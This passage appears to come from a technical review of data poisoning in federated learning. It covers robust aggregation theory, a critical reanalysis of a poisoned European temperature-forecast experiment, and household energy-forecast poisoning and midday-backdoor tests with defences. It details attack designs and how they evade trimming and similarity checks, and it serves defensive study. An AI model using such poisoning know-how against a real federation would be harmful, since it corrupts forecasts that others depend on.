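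| Values sent | Honest mean | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 to 8, one attacker at 100 | 4.5 | 15.1 | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 (tie) |
| Honest 1 to 8, one attacker at 8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Honest 1 to 6, three attackers at 100 | 3.5 | 35.7 | 31.4 | 5 | 3 or 4 (tie) |
| Honest 1 to 4, five attackers at 100 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, the trimmed mean discards 1 and 100 and averages the numbers from 2 to 8. In the second, it discards 1 and one of the two 8s, with the same result. An attacker's value inside the honest range can survive trimming, but it changes the mean little. Whatever a single attacker sends, the trimmed mean in this example stays between 4 and 5. In the third row, the coordinator removes only one of the three false values, and the other two pull the result up to 31.4. To remove all three, it would have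 to drop three values from each end, leaving only three of the nine.

The same arithmetic applies to the weather attacks. Chichifoi and colleagues chose a trim ratio of 0.2, which amounts to 1.8 values per end for nine clients, or one if the software rounds down. Dropping one value from each end gives these predictions:

| Poisoned clients | Bias attack, plain mean (K) | Bias attack, trimmed mean (K) | Patch error, plain mean (K) | Patch error, trimmed mean (K) |
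|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | 0 | +3.9 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.67 | −0.57 | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| 5 | −1.11 | −1.14 | +19.5 | +20.1 |

With five poisoned clients, trimming makes the result slightly worse because it removes one poisoned and one sound value, which raises the poisoned share from five in nine to four in seven. The median would remove the error completely with one or three poisoned clients, but with five the full error of −2 K or +35.2 K would remain.

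### Why a majority defeats every rule

The breakdown point of a rule is the fraction of corrupted clients at which it can no longer guarantee a limited error. No rule can have a breakdown point above one half if the coordinator has only the updates to go on. Suppose five clients send −2 and four send 0. Either group could be the honest one, and the coordinator receives the same nine numbers in both cases. Any rule therefore gives the same answer both times, so it must be wrong by at least 1 in one of the cases. If the groups were 200 apart instead of 2, it would be wrong by at least 100.

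Some rules tolerate fewer corrupted clients. Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for Krum only if 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most three corrupted clients out of nine. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) presents a slightly modified version of Krum that works for any corrupted minority, so it could tolerate four out of nine.

Krum's proof also assumes that the honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they vary little compared with the gradient. The gradient describes how the model's error changes with each parameter, and training uses it to reduce that error. With nine clients, the proof's formula limits the variation to about 22% of the gradient's length if one client is corrupted, and 9% if three are. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the error approaches a minimum, so a federation could meet this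 condition early in training and fail it later.

For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues require the fraction trimmed from each end to be at least the fraction of corrupted clients and less than one half. Trimming one value in nine therefore covers one corrupted client but not two. If N is the number of training examples per client, n the number of clients and β the trimmed fraction, the error is at most of the order of

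β/√N + 1/√(nN)

for loss functions with a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Both terms shrink as the archives grow. The researchers also prove that no method can do fundamentally better than a bound of this form with β replaced by the true corrupted fraction.

They tested the rules on images of handwritten digits, which they divided at random among 40 machines. Two of the machines trained on wrong labels. Accuracy was 88.0% without the wrong labels, and 76.8% with them under plain averaging. Replacing the plain average with the median raised accuracy to 87.2%, and the trimmed mean raised it to 86.9%.

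This is good evidence that both rules work when all clients draw on the same kind of data, but the theorems give little assurance for a weather federation. The median theorem requires many more clients than the model has parameters, a condition that nine institutions sharing a neural network cannot meet. The error bound in the trimmed-mean theorem grows with the number of parameters. Both theorems also assume that every client's data come from the same distribution.

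### The error floor from honest differences

Suppose eight weather services need no offset and a ninth sends −3 K. If the ninth is a mountain service that needs this correction, the average of the honest clients is −0.33 K. If its archive is poisoned, the honest average is 0 K. The coordinator can't tell which is true, so any value it picks will be at least 0.17 K wrong in one of the two cases.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a general version of this argument. Let δ be the fraction of corrupted clients and ζ² the limit on how much the honest clients' gradients vary around their average. For any training method, there are problems on which the final squared gradient is at least of the order of δζ², whereas an uncorrupted run could bring it to zero. More training rounds do not lower this minimum, and neither would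 larger archives, which reduce random noise but not the differences between climates.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) quantify the floor in *Fixing by Mixing*. They rate an aggregation rule by a coefficient κ, such that the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates. They prove that when f of n clients are corrupted, no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

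The trimmed mean comes close to this limit when few clients are corrupted. For one corrupted client in nine, the lowest possible κ is 0.14. Without their constant factors, the researchers' formulas give 0.16 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum and 1.3 for the median.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, shows that differences between clients can also lower the breakdown point. It assumes that the variance of the honest gradients is at most G² + B²‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the average honest gradient. G describes the differences that remain when the shared model fits as well as it can, and B describes how fast the differences grow as the model moves away from that point. The paper proves that no method can guarantee a limited error unless the corrupted fraction is below 1/(2 + B²), which is the familiar one half when B is zero.

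For nine clients, the two results give the following limits. The third column assumes the honest clients' offsets have a standard deviation of 1 K.

| Corrupted clients | Lowest possible κ | Best possible worst-case guarantee (K) | B² must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 0.38 | 7 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

With a regional spread of 1 K, the best possible guarantee against one attacker therefore still allows an error of 0.38 K, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.22 K error that the simple bias attack causes in a plain average. The guarantee covers the worst possible attack, and most attacks would cause a smaller error.

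Nobody appears to have measured B for a weather federation, so it is unclear which rows of the table would apply to one. Experiments with images of digits suggest that the lower breakdown point matters in practice. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of only one digit and added between one and nine attackers. The trimmed mean, the median, Krum and a related rule all failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients, even with an extra step designed for uneven data. Data from different weather regions overlap much more, since most regions have both warm and cold days.

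A coordinator also has to decide how many corrupted clients to prepare for, and assuming too many raises the floor. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that the floor is proportional to f̂/(n − f − f̂), where f is the true number of corrupted clients and f̂ the assumed number. With nine clients, one of them corrupted, this factor is 1/7 if the coordinator assumes one and 1 if it assumes four, so the overestimate raises the floor sevenfold.

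*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) contains a newer proof of the floor with two honest clients and one parameter. The two clients' errors are lowest at different parameter values, and their average error is lowest at zero. The proof uses an aggregation rule that meets the formal definition of robustness but leads training to a nonzero value. The definition allows the rule to deviate slightly from the honest average, which is enough to move the final model.

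### Regions with different climates

Robust rules can harm honest clients even when nobody attacks. Suppose five lowland services need no offset and four mountain services need −1.8 K. The plain mean is −0.8 K, which suits neither group. The median is 0, which is correct for the lowlands but leaves every mountain forecast 1.8 K too warm. Trimming one value from each end gives −0.77 K, almost the same as the plain mean.

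Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with 20 clients and no attackers. They used images of handwritten digits, made some digits much rarer than others and divided the images unevenly among the clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. With evenly divided data, all three reached about 98% or more. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned the common digits but little about the rare ones. In a weather federation, data from the only alpine or Arctic member could be the equivalent of a rare digit.

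Regional differences can also hide an attack. Suppose the nine clients' honest offsets are −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 K, with an average of 0. If an attacker lowers the +1 client's targets by 2 K, that client sends −1, well inside the honest range. The plain mean moves by −0.22 K. The trimmed mean moves by −0.29 K, because trimming doesn't remove the poisoned value, which now counts for a seventh of the average instead of a ninth. The median moves by −1 K, but it would not have moved if the poisoned client had started at +3, so the damage to the median depends on which region the attacker reaches.

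Attackers can exploit this weakness just by copying an honest client. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, five of 25 clients repeated the updates of one honest client, so their updates were impossible to tell from honest ones. With unevenly divided data, accuracy was 92.7% for plain averaging, 64.3% for the median and 37.3% for Krum.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) go further in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* and prove that the plain mean can be the better choice. Their poisoned clients have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol, so their gradients stay within a fixed distance of the honest average. If the honest clients' data differ enough, the plain mean has a smaller error bound than the robust rules they analysed. The bias attack and the patch attack both fit this description, although a value 35 K too warm allows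 much larger gradient deviations than a 2 K shift.

The theory therefore supports plain averaging more strongly against a small bias than against a hot patch. Chichifoi and colleagues measured the opposite pattern, in which trimming helped against the bias but made patch attacks by one or three clients worse.

Two proposed remedies mix the updates before applying a robust rule. In bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues divide the clients into small random groups and average each group's updates. The averages differ less than the original updates, but one corrupted client corrupts its whole group's average. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports that groups of two can lower a breakdown point from one half to one quarter. Nine clients would form four pairs and one single, so three attackers in different groups would control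 three of the five averages. In the digit test without attackers, groups of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6%.

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. With honest values from 1 to 8 and an attacker at 100, each honest value becomes 4.5, the honest average, and the attacker's becomes 16.9. The median or trimmed mean of the mixed values is then 4.5. Mixing brings several rules, including Krum and the median, to within a constant factor of the lowest possible κ, but it can't lower that minimum.

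The floor disappears if one model can fit every honest client perfectly. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that robust training can then reach the correct solution, provided the corrupted fraction is small enough. The honest gradients all approach zero, so a corrupted update stands out more and more. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks can usually fit every client this well. A weather model might come closer to doing so if it received each place's elevation and location as inputs, because it could then learn different corrections for the Alps and the Po Valley. A small network that receives only two temperature maps has less information to tell the regions apart.

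## The experiment on federated temperature forecasts for Europe

The most direct evidence on poisoned temperature forecasts comes from one experiment by Chichifoi and colleagues. They simulated a federation of nine European regions, corrupted the training targets of one, three or five clients, and compared the shared model's forecasts with the true maps. When one client's targets were 2 K too cold, the shared forecasts became 1.9 K too cold. Adding a false hot patch to the targets did little harm with one or three poisoned clients but a great deal with five. Combining the clients' updates with a trimmed mean stopped the cold-bias attack, but it made the patch attack much worse when one or three clients were poisoned.

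Several of these results conflict with averaging theory, and one row of the published table seems to contain figures copied from another. The experiment is good evidence that false targets can spoil shared forecasts, but it leaves very uncertain how much damage one client can do.

### Data, model and training

The researchers used CERRA maps of air temperature two metres above the ground from January 2015 to December 2020. They took a square from the middle of the European domain and divided it into a 3 × 3 grid of equal tiles, one for each simulated client. Each tile has 64 × 64 points, so it is about 350 km across. Six years of three-hourly maps come to 17,536 per client, some of which must have gone into the test set. All clients covered the same dates with tiles of the same size, so weighting the average by data size should make no difference.

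The model was a small U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks a map in stages to pick out large-scale patterns and then enlarges it again. Direct connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. This U-Net had two stages in each half. It used two successive temperature maps to predict the next one, three hours ahead, with no information about elevation, wind or time of day.

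Each client trained on one example at a time to minimise the MSE, and the server combined the results with FedAvg. Chichifoi and colleagues chose FedAvg because it is simple, efficient and widely used. They acknowledge that other aggregation rules may suit uneven data better.

Without an attack, the model had an RMSE of 2.03 K, a mean absolute error of 1.51 K and a mean bias of −0.04 K. The researchers call this satisfactory, but they do not compare it with a centrally trained model or with the simplest forecast, that the temperature will stay the same. Weather services forecast days ahead with far larger models, which might react differently to poisoned data.

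### The two attacks

The bias attack lowers every target temperature of a poisoned client by 2 K. This is a change of only about 0.025 on the model's scale, where 0 stands for 238.56 K and 1 for 318.18 K. The input maps stay correct, so the client learns to forecast a sudden 2 K drop that never happens.

The patch attack puts a square of false 45 °C readings, the top of the model's scale, in the upper left corner of every poisoned client's target maps. The researchers designed the square, which is about 110 km across, to imitate a strong local heat anomaly such as an urban heat island, although few cities are that large or that hot all year.

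The researchers ran each type of attack with one, three and five poisoned clients, starting the poisoning in either round 0 or round 5, for twelve attacks in all.

### Results with plain averaging

| Attack | Poisoned clients | MSE, start in round 0 (K²) | Mean bias (K) | MSE, start in round 5 (K²) | Mean bias (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.124 | −0.043 | | |
| Bias | 1 | 7.742 | −1.882 | 4.462 (doubtful) | −1.745 |
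| Bias | 3 | 8.595 | −2.078 | 7.603 | −1.872 |
| Bias | 5 | 8.250 | −2.094 | 6.999 | −1.711 |
| Patch | 1 | 4.274 | +0.392 | 4.462 | +0.208 |
| Patch | 3 | 4.742 | +0.177 | 4.756 | −0.031 |
| Patch | 5 | 22.168 | +1.105 | 20.100 | +1.058 |

The bias attack had nearly the same effect with one, three or five poisoned clients. Chichifoi and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned clients matters less than how long the poisoning lasts. They argue that one steady bias comes to dominate the shared model because the server averages it in again every round. The averaging calculation contradicts this, because extra rounds do not raise the limit on one client's influence.

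They also argue that a uniform error would escape checks that look for unusual spatial patterns, and their results support this. They measured structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The score was 0.756 without an attack and between 0.756 and 0.761 with three or five biased clients. The maps therefore looked as realistic as before, although comparing them with thermometer readings would still have revealed the error.

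The patch attack's effect depended heavily on the number of poisoned clients. One or three poisoned clients raised the MSE by 4% to 15%, while five raised it more than fivefold. According to Chichifoi and colleagues, honest clients dilute the false patch as long as they clearly outnumber the poisoned ones, but the patch persists once about half the clients are poisoned.

The figures for five patched clients are consistent with each other. If all the extra error lies inside the patch, which covers 9.8% of the map, the rise in mean bias implies that forecasts there were about 12 K too warm on average, the rise in mean absolute error implies a typical error of about the same size, and the rise in MSE implies an RMSE of about 14 K. An RMSE somewhat above the mean error is normal, because the size of the error would vary with the weather and the region.

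For every number of poisoned clients, the bias attack shifted forecasts further when it started in round 0 than when it started later. This fits *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which tested several kinds of models and found the most harm when attackers were active throughout training or in the later rounds.

With one or three patched clients, the late attack led to a slightly higher MSE than the early one. Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that honest clients have more time to dilute an early attack, while a late one leaves too few rounds for recovery. But for three clients the difference is only 0.3%, which could easily be chance. The explanation also assumes the poisoning stops at some point. According to the paper, the poisoning begins in round 0 or 5, so neither attack would be followed by clean rounds.

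### Results with the trimmed mean

The researchers then repeated the early attacks with the trimmed mean and a trim ratio of 0.2. These are the MSEs in K²:

| Poisoned clients | Bias attack, plain average | Bias attack, trimmed mean | Patch attack, plain average | Patch attack, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.124 | 4.391 | 4.124 | 4.391 |
| 1 | 7.742 | 4.682 | 4.274 | 15.813 |
| 3 | 8.595 | 4.295 | 4.742 | 33.350 |
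| 5 | 8.250 | 4.354 | 22.168 | 22.421 |

Trimming raised the MSE by 6% when there was no attack. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term "robustness tax" for this kind of loss of accuracy, which comes from discarding honest but unusual updates.

The trimmed model stayed close to normal under the bias attack. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that a uniform temperature shift pushes the poisoned clients' parameters outside the usual range, where trimming removes them. They think a local patch changes the parameters less distinctively, so that its effect is hidden among the natural differences between regions and trimming keeps the poisoned values while discarding honest ones.

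Regional differences do not account for the size of the damage, though it is reasonable to suspect them, since *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the robustness of the trimmed mean is unclear when honest clients' data differ. Even if trimming kept every parameter of a single patched client, that client's weight would rise only from a ninth to a seventh, and the added MSE, which grows with the square of the weight, would rise by a factor of about 1.7. In the experiment, it rose from 0.15 to 11.4 K², a factor of 76. For three patched clients, the factor was 47.

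With trimming, three patched clients did more damage than five, which is also odd. Neither averaging theory nor the researchers' explanation accounts for this.

### Errors and gaps in the published figures

A constant shift changes the mean bias but not the variance of the errors. The variance, which is the MSE minus the squared bias, should therefore be about 4.1 K² for every bias attack, as it is for the clean model.

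| Bias attack | MSE (K²) | Squared mean bias (K²) | Difference (K²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 client, round 0 | 7.742 | 3.54 | 4.20 |
| 1 client, round 5 | 4.462 | 3.05 | 1.42 |
| 3 clients, round 0 | 8.595 | 4.32 | 4.28 |
| 3 clients, round 5 | 7.603 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| 5 clients, round 0 | 8.250 | 4.38 | 3.87 |
| 5 clients, round 5 | 6.999 | 2.93 | 4.07 |

Five of the six attacks pass this test. The late bias attack by one client fails because its remaining error would be only about a third of the clean model's. Its MSE, RMSE, mean absolute error and structural similarity are identical, to three decimal places, to those of the late patch attack by one client. Someone probably copied these four figures into the wrong row, since they fit the patch attack, whose mean bias is small. If the bias of −1.745 K is correct, the true MSE for the late bias attack should be about 7.2 K².

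The "min bias" and "max bias" columns in the published table also have misleading names. The minimum is higher than the maximum in all 13 rows. With five biased clients from round 0, the two values are −3.0 and −3.8 K, but the mean bias is −2.1 K, which is outside that range, so they can't be the smallest and largest local biases. They may be the errors in the lowest and highest temperatures that each model forecasts.

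This affects one of the paper's main claims, that the patch attack caused regional anomalies of more than +3.5 K. The only matching number in the table is a "min bias" of 3.563 K. If that column describes the lowest temperature, the figure is the error in the coldest forecast, which was 3.6 K too warm, and not the error of a region. The error inside the patch was probably much larger, as the 12 K estimate suggests.

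Some headline figures also differ from the table. In the abstract, the researchers say that one biased client shifts forecasts by up to −1.7 K, but the table lists a shift of −1.88 K. They also say that patch attacks more than triple the MSE, but five patched clients raised it more than fivefold.

The abstract gives a degradation of 2–13% under bias attacks with trimming, but the two figures use different baselines. The 13% compares one poisoned client under trimming with the clean model under plain averaging. The 2% apparently compares three poisoned clients with the clean trimmed model, but in that case the error fell by 2%. Relative to the clean trimmed model, the MSE changed by between −2% and +7%.

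For patch attacks, the abstract reports an increase in MSE of 281–603%. The 603% figure compares trimming with plain averaging under the same attack by three clients. No pair of published MSEs gives the 281% figure. Compared with the trimmed model without an attack, MSE rises by 260% with one attacking client, 660% with three and 411% with five.

The paper also describes parts of the method inconsistently. One passage gives five rounds with two local epochs (passes through the training data) each, while another gives ten rounds with ten epochs each. The second version fits the late attacks better, because five rounds numbered from 0 would end before round 5. A formula adds the hot patch to the model's inputs, but the software, as described, adds it only to the targets.

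Chichifoi and colleagues report no repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary with a different random start. The bias attacks give a rough idea of this variation. A constant shift should not change the differences in the table above, yet they vary by up to 0.4 K² even without the faulty row. Gaps of a few tenths between other MSEs may therefore be due to chance, including the trimmed model's slightly better results with three or five biased clients than with none.

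Chichifoi and colleagues posted a second version of the paper on 16 December 2025, one day after the first. Nobody appears to have published a correction, a journal version or an independent replication since then.

### The conflict with averaging theory

The next table compares the simple predictions for nine equal clients with the MSE that each attack added. The predictions assume that training can adjust the forecasts inside and outside the patch separately, and that trimming removes one value from each end. Each cell gives the predicted value first and the measured one second, in K².

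| Poisoned clients | Bias attack, plain average | Bias attack, trimmed mean | Patch attack, plain average | Patch attack, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 / 3.6 | 0 / 0.3 | 1.5 / 0.15 | 0 / 11.4 |
| 3 | 0.44 / 4.5 | 0.33 / −0.1 | 13 / 0.6 | 10 / 29 |
| 5 | 1.2 / 4.1 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 37 / 18 | 40 / 18 |

Under plain averaging, the bias attack did far more damage than predicted, and the patch attack did less. One biased client lowered the mean forecast by 1.84 K relative to the clean model, more than eight times the predicted 0.22 K. Five clients lowered it by 2.05 K, less than twice the prediction.

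The patch attacks may have been weak because averaging model parameters disproportionately weakens behaviour that depends on several of them together. To reproduce the patch, a network has to recognise the corner of the map and then raise the temperature there. Suppose a separate parameter controls each step, and the result depends on their product. If both parameters are 1 in a poisoned client and 0 in an honest one, averaging one poisoned client with eight honest ones reduces each parameter to 1/9 and their product to 1/81.

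On this assumption, the patch would be 3.9 K too warm with three patched clients and 10.9 K too warm with five. The measured mean biases imply about 2 K and 12 K, which are closer to these values than to the simple prediction of 11.7 K and 19.5 K. A real network has many more parameters, but the example shows how averaging alone could produce a threshold.

The same reasoning doesn't help with the bias attack, which requires a change to only one constant in the network's last layer.

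The trimmed results are even harder to explain, because the measured MSE did not rise. With five biased clients, most of the values left after trimming should still be poisoned, even if the software rounded the trim ratio up and removed two values from each end. The forecasts should therefore be more than 1 K too cold, which would add at least 1.3 K² to the MSE.

Other experiments agree with the theory here. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained four clients to predict how long aircraft engines would last, and repeated the runs with different random starts. When two of the four clients colluded, the trimmed mean and the median failed as completely as plain averaging. In *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack*, the median was one of the two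 best defences, but its performance fell sharply once more than half the clients were fully poisoned.

With one patched client, theory and experiment disagree in the opposite direction. Trimming should keep every parameter of the shared model within the range set by the honest clients, but the MSE still rose from 4.4 to 15.8 K².

### Possible explanations

One possibility is that the nine models, trained on different regions, become very different before their parameters are averaged. A client that trains for ten epochs on up to 17,536 examples, one at a time, could adjust its model more than 100,000 times in a round. The averaged model's forecasts could then differ considerably from the average of the nine models' forecasts, and a poisoned client might have more influence than its weight in the average suggests.

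Trimming can make this worse because it may take different parameters from different clients. Suppose a forecast depends on the product of two parameters. One honest client has the values 2 and 3, and another has 3 and 2, so both get 6. Taking the first value from one client and the second from the other could produce 2 × 2 = 4 or 3 × 3 = 9, which are both wrong even though each parameter is within the honest range.

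This could explain why the trimmed mean failed against one patched client, but it is less clear why the problem would be so mild in the other trimmed runs. Trimming raised the error by only 0.27 K² without an attack and caused no serious damage under the bias attack, so something about the patched client would have to make the mixture much worse. Mixing also doesn't obviously explain why the bias attack produced almost −2 K every time.

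Random variation between runs may explain the small differences and perhaps some of the large ones. A trimmed model could occasionally train badly, and a single run would not show how often that happens. However, six separate runs of the bias attack all produced a mean bias between −1.7 and −2.1 K, which is too consistent to be due to chance.

The software may also have contained a fault. For example, a program that lowered the targets of all nine clients by mistake would produce a bias of about −2 K however many clients were meant to be poisoned, which is close to what the researchers measured. But the trimmed mean would not have removed a bias that all nine clients shared, so this explanation also requires that the trimmed runs either lacked the fault or left out the poisoning. Neither mistake would explain the patch results.

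These explanations could also apply together, and the published figures do not show which is correct. Chichifoi and colleagues name a public repository for their code, so others could check which clients the program poisoned and how it trimmed the parameters. A rerun that recorded the mean bias after every round would also help, especially for the trimmed runs, where the researchers give only the MSE. If averaging works as expected, one biased client should bring the mean bias close to −0.2 K and no further.

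### Comparison with the earlier cross-silo finding

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect on a federation of institutions, even with plain averaging. Later work takes a similar view of small attacks. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that averaging can dilute wrongly labelled data enough to make the attack largely ineffective. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which describes an exercise in training a shared model on participants' drawings, predicts that a single poisoner will have little effect as long as honest participants contribute drawings of the same class.

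Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues scored classification accuracy, which counts only whether the model picks the right category. Suppose eight honest models give the right category a probability of 95% and one poisoned model gives it 5%. The average is 85%, so the classifier still picks the right category and its accuracy does not change. But an average of nine temperature forecasts always includes a ninth of one model's bias.

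Shejwalkar and colleagues also compared the highest accuracy that each model reached in any round, with and without an attack. This can hide harm that develops late in training. For the late bias attacks on temperature forecasts, the best round would probably come before the poisoning started, so the measured harm would be close to zero.

The temperature experiment also had much more poisoned data, since one poisoned client held a ninth of all the training targets. Another study found large effects on continuous forecasts too. *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) reports that data poisoning raised errors by up to 131%.

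These differences explain why poisoning that leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged could still shift a temperature forecast, but not why one client in nine would shift it by almost 2 K. If a replication found a shift of about 0.2 K, the two studies would be compatible, and a single biased archive would be a minor problem for a federation of this size. If it confirmed the larger shift, the reassuring result for classifiers would not apply to temperature forecasts.

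## Experiments on federated energy forecasts and on centrally trained weather models

One poisoned client can degrade shared energy forecasts as well as shared weather forecasts. In a simulation with Australian homes, a poisoned client raised other homes' forecast errors by up to 46% for electricity use and up to 131% for solar power. Each attacker had half the weight in its group, so the harm should be smaller in a larger federation. The other homes undid the damage by retraining the shared model on their own data.

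Researchers have also attacked centrally trained weather models after training, by altering the weather data from which a model starts its forecast. Small changes were enough to add extreme weather to the forecast or hide it. These attacks assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model, as every member of a federation does.

### Poisoned data from households

Sievers and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used half-hourly meter readings from 20 homes in New South Wales. Their models forecast each home's electricity use (load), solar generation and net demand (load minus solar generation). The inputs were earlier energy readings, the time, and measured temperature, humidity, wind speed and wind direction.

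The researchers randomly paired the homes, with one attacker in each pair, and trained each pair for three rounds with plain averaging. The attacker altered only the energy readings in its training inputs. The weather data stayed correct, and according to the paper's formulas, the targets did too. In the experiment on European temperatures, by contrast, the inputs were correct and the targets were false.

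Some attackers added random noise. Others added perturbations that a separate network had learned to make as harmful as possible. The researchers capped each change at 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 on the normalised scale of the readings. The RMSE of the other homes' forecasts rose by these amounts:

| Forecast | Random, 0.3 | Random, 0.6 | Random, 0.9 | Learned, 0.3 | Learned, 0.6 | Learned, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
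| Load | 4% | 14% | 20% | 20% | 26% | 46% |
| Solar | 10% | 26% | 41% | 41% | 93% | 131% |
| Net demand | 7% | 22% | 27% | 25% | 49% | 27% |

The weakest learned perturbations harmed solar forecasts as much as the strongest random noise. Sievers and colleagues suggest that random errors partly cancel when the coordinator averages the models, while learned perturbations push the shared model in a consistent direction. They have no explanation for why the strongest learned perturbations harmed net demand forecasts less than the medium-strength ones.

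The size of the error also depended on the network. The strongest learned perturbations raised the solar forecast error by 152% in a simple network, but by 109% in one that weights and combines several small networks.

These changes to the data were very large. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the errors suggests, a change of 0.9 could make a dark night look like a bright midday in the solar readings. Anyone who looked at the home's data would notice such a change but could easily miss a small constant bias.

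The attackers' forecasts also got worse, because the attackers used the same shared model. Their solar forecast error rose by 128%, almost as much as the other homes'. A member that needs good forecasts therefore has little reason to attack this way, unless it keeps a separate, uncorrupted model. This would not deter an outsider who has broken into a member's system.

Sievers and colleagues measured only RMSE, so it is unclear whether the poisoned forecasts were too high, too low or just more erratic. This makes it harder to estimate what the errors would cost.

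### A backdoor at midday

In a second experiment, the attacker altered only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30. The aim was a backdoor that would spoil forecasts in those two hours and leave the rest of the day alone. With the strongest changes, the other homes' RMSE rose as follows:

| Forecast | Random, inside the window | Learned, inside the window | Random, other hours | Learned, other hours |
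|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 14% | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| Solar | 18% | 48% | 17% | 25% |
| Net demand | 24% | 26% | 4% | 4% |

For load and net demand, the damage stayed mostly inside the window. The solar backdoor also raised the error by 25% at other times, so a home that tracked its forecast errors would have a fair chance of noticing it.

The paper's abstract describes learned perturbations as consistently more effective than random ones, but the random backdoor did more harm in load forecasting. The researchers also report slightly different figures for the same backdoor in their defence tests, such as 45% instead of 48% for solar, so differences of a few percentage points may mean little.

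The published ranges of error across individual homes are clearly wrong for the backdoor. They are identical to the ranges for ordinary poisoning, and for load under the learned backdoor, the average error in the window is 0.084, which is below the range's minimum of 0.124. Someone probably copied the ranges from the poisoning results. The averages in the table do not depend on them.

### Why solar forecasts suffered most

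Sievers and colleagues think solar forecasts are vulnerable because solar generation is regular and similar from home to home, so a perturbation that distorts one home's forecast also distorts its partner's. Load depends on each household's habits, so false data from one home carry over less well to another.

However, part of the difference comes from expressing the damage as a percentage. The clean solar model had an RMSE of 0.068 and the clean load model 0.116, so the same added error is a larger percentage increase for solar. The strongest learned perturbations added 0.020 to the solar MSE and 0.015 to the load MSE, a much smaller gap than the one between the RMSE increases of 131% for solar and 46% for load. If the load model had started with the solar model's error, adding 0.015 to its MSE would have raised its RMSE by 106%. Random noise added less to the MSE for solar than for load.

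The backdoor results are better evidence for the researchers' explanation. The learned backdoor added about 14 times as much to the MSE for solar as for load. A low starting error can't be the reason, because around midday the clean solar forecasts had larger errors than the clean load forecasts.

Temperature probably resembles solar power more than load in this respect, because neighbouring regions often warm and cool together. But nobody has tested learned perturbations on a federated temperature model.

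### An attacker with half the weight

In a group of two, the attacker contributes half of the average. Sievers and colleagues chose this size as a stress test, and it is severe. The group has no honest majority, so no aggregation rule could protect it just by comparing updates.

The researchers also tried groups of five, in which the attacker had 20% of the weight. The learned attack raised the solar error by 35% instead of 131%. This is close to what averaging theory gives. If the added error is proportional to the attacker's weight, the added MSE falls to (0.2 / 0.5)², or 16%, of its previous value, and the solar RMSE rises by 30%.

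The theory is less accurate for the other forecasts. It predicts a 9% rise for load, but the measured rise was 1%. For net demand, it predicts 5%, and the measured rise was 9%. The largest gap was for random noise in the solar readings, with 8% predicted and 19% measured. Groups of five also had more honest data to learn from, which may explain why the rise for load was smaller than predicted.

On the same assumption, a rough estimate is that one attacker in nine would raise the solar error by about 10%. The results don't suggest that one client has nearly as much influence here as in the European temperature experiment.

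### Four defences for energy forecasts

Sievers and colleagues tested three defences. The first was to use larger groups. The second was to weight each client's model by its error on validation data, which are examples set aside for checking a model. The third was local retraining, in which each honest home trained the finished shared model on its own data for up to 50 more passes. The researchers also combined all three.

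The next table compares the honest homes' RMSE under the strongest learned perturbations with that of a clean model, in groups of two. The backdoor rows include only the two hours under attack.

| Attack | No defence | Groups of five | Weighting | Retraining | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, load | +46% | +1% | +4% | −11% | −17% |
| Poisoning, solar | +131% | +35% | +2% | −2% | +1% |
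| Poisoning, net demand | +27% | +9% | +4% | −13% | −18% |
| Backdoor, load | +10% | −4% | +13% | −4% | −12% |
| Backdoor, solar | +45% | +14% | +10% | 0% | +1% |
| Backdoor, net demand | +27% | +8% | +21% | −4% | −11% |

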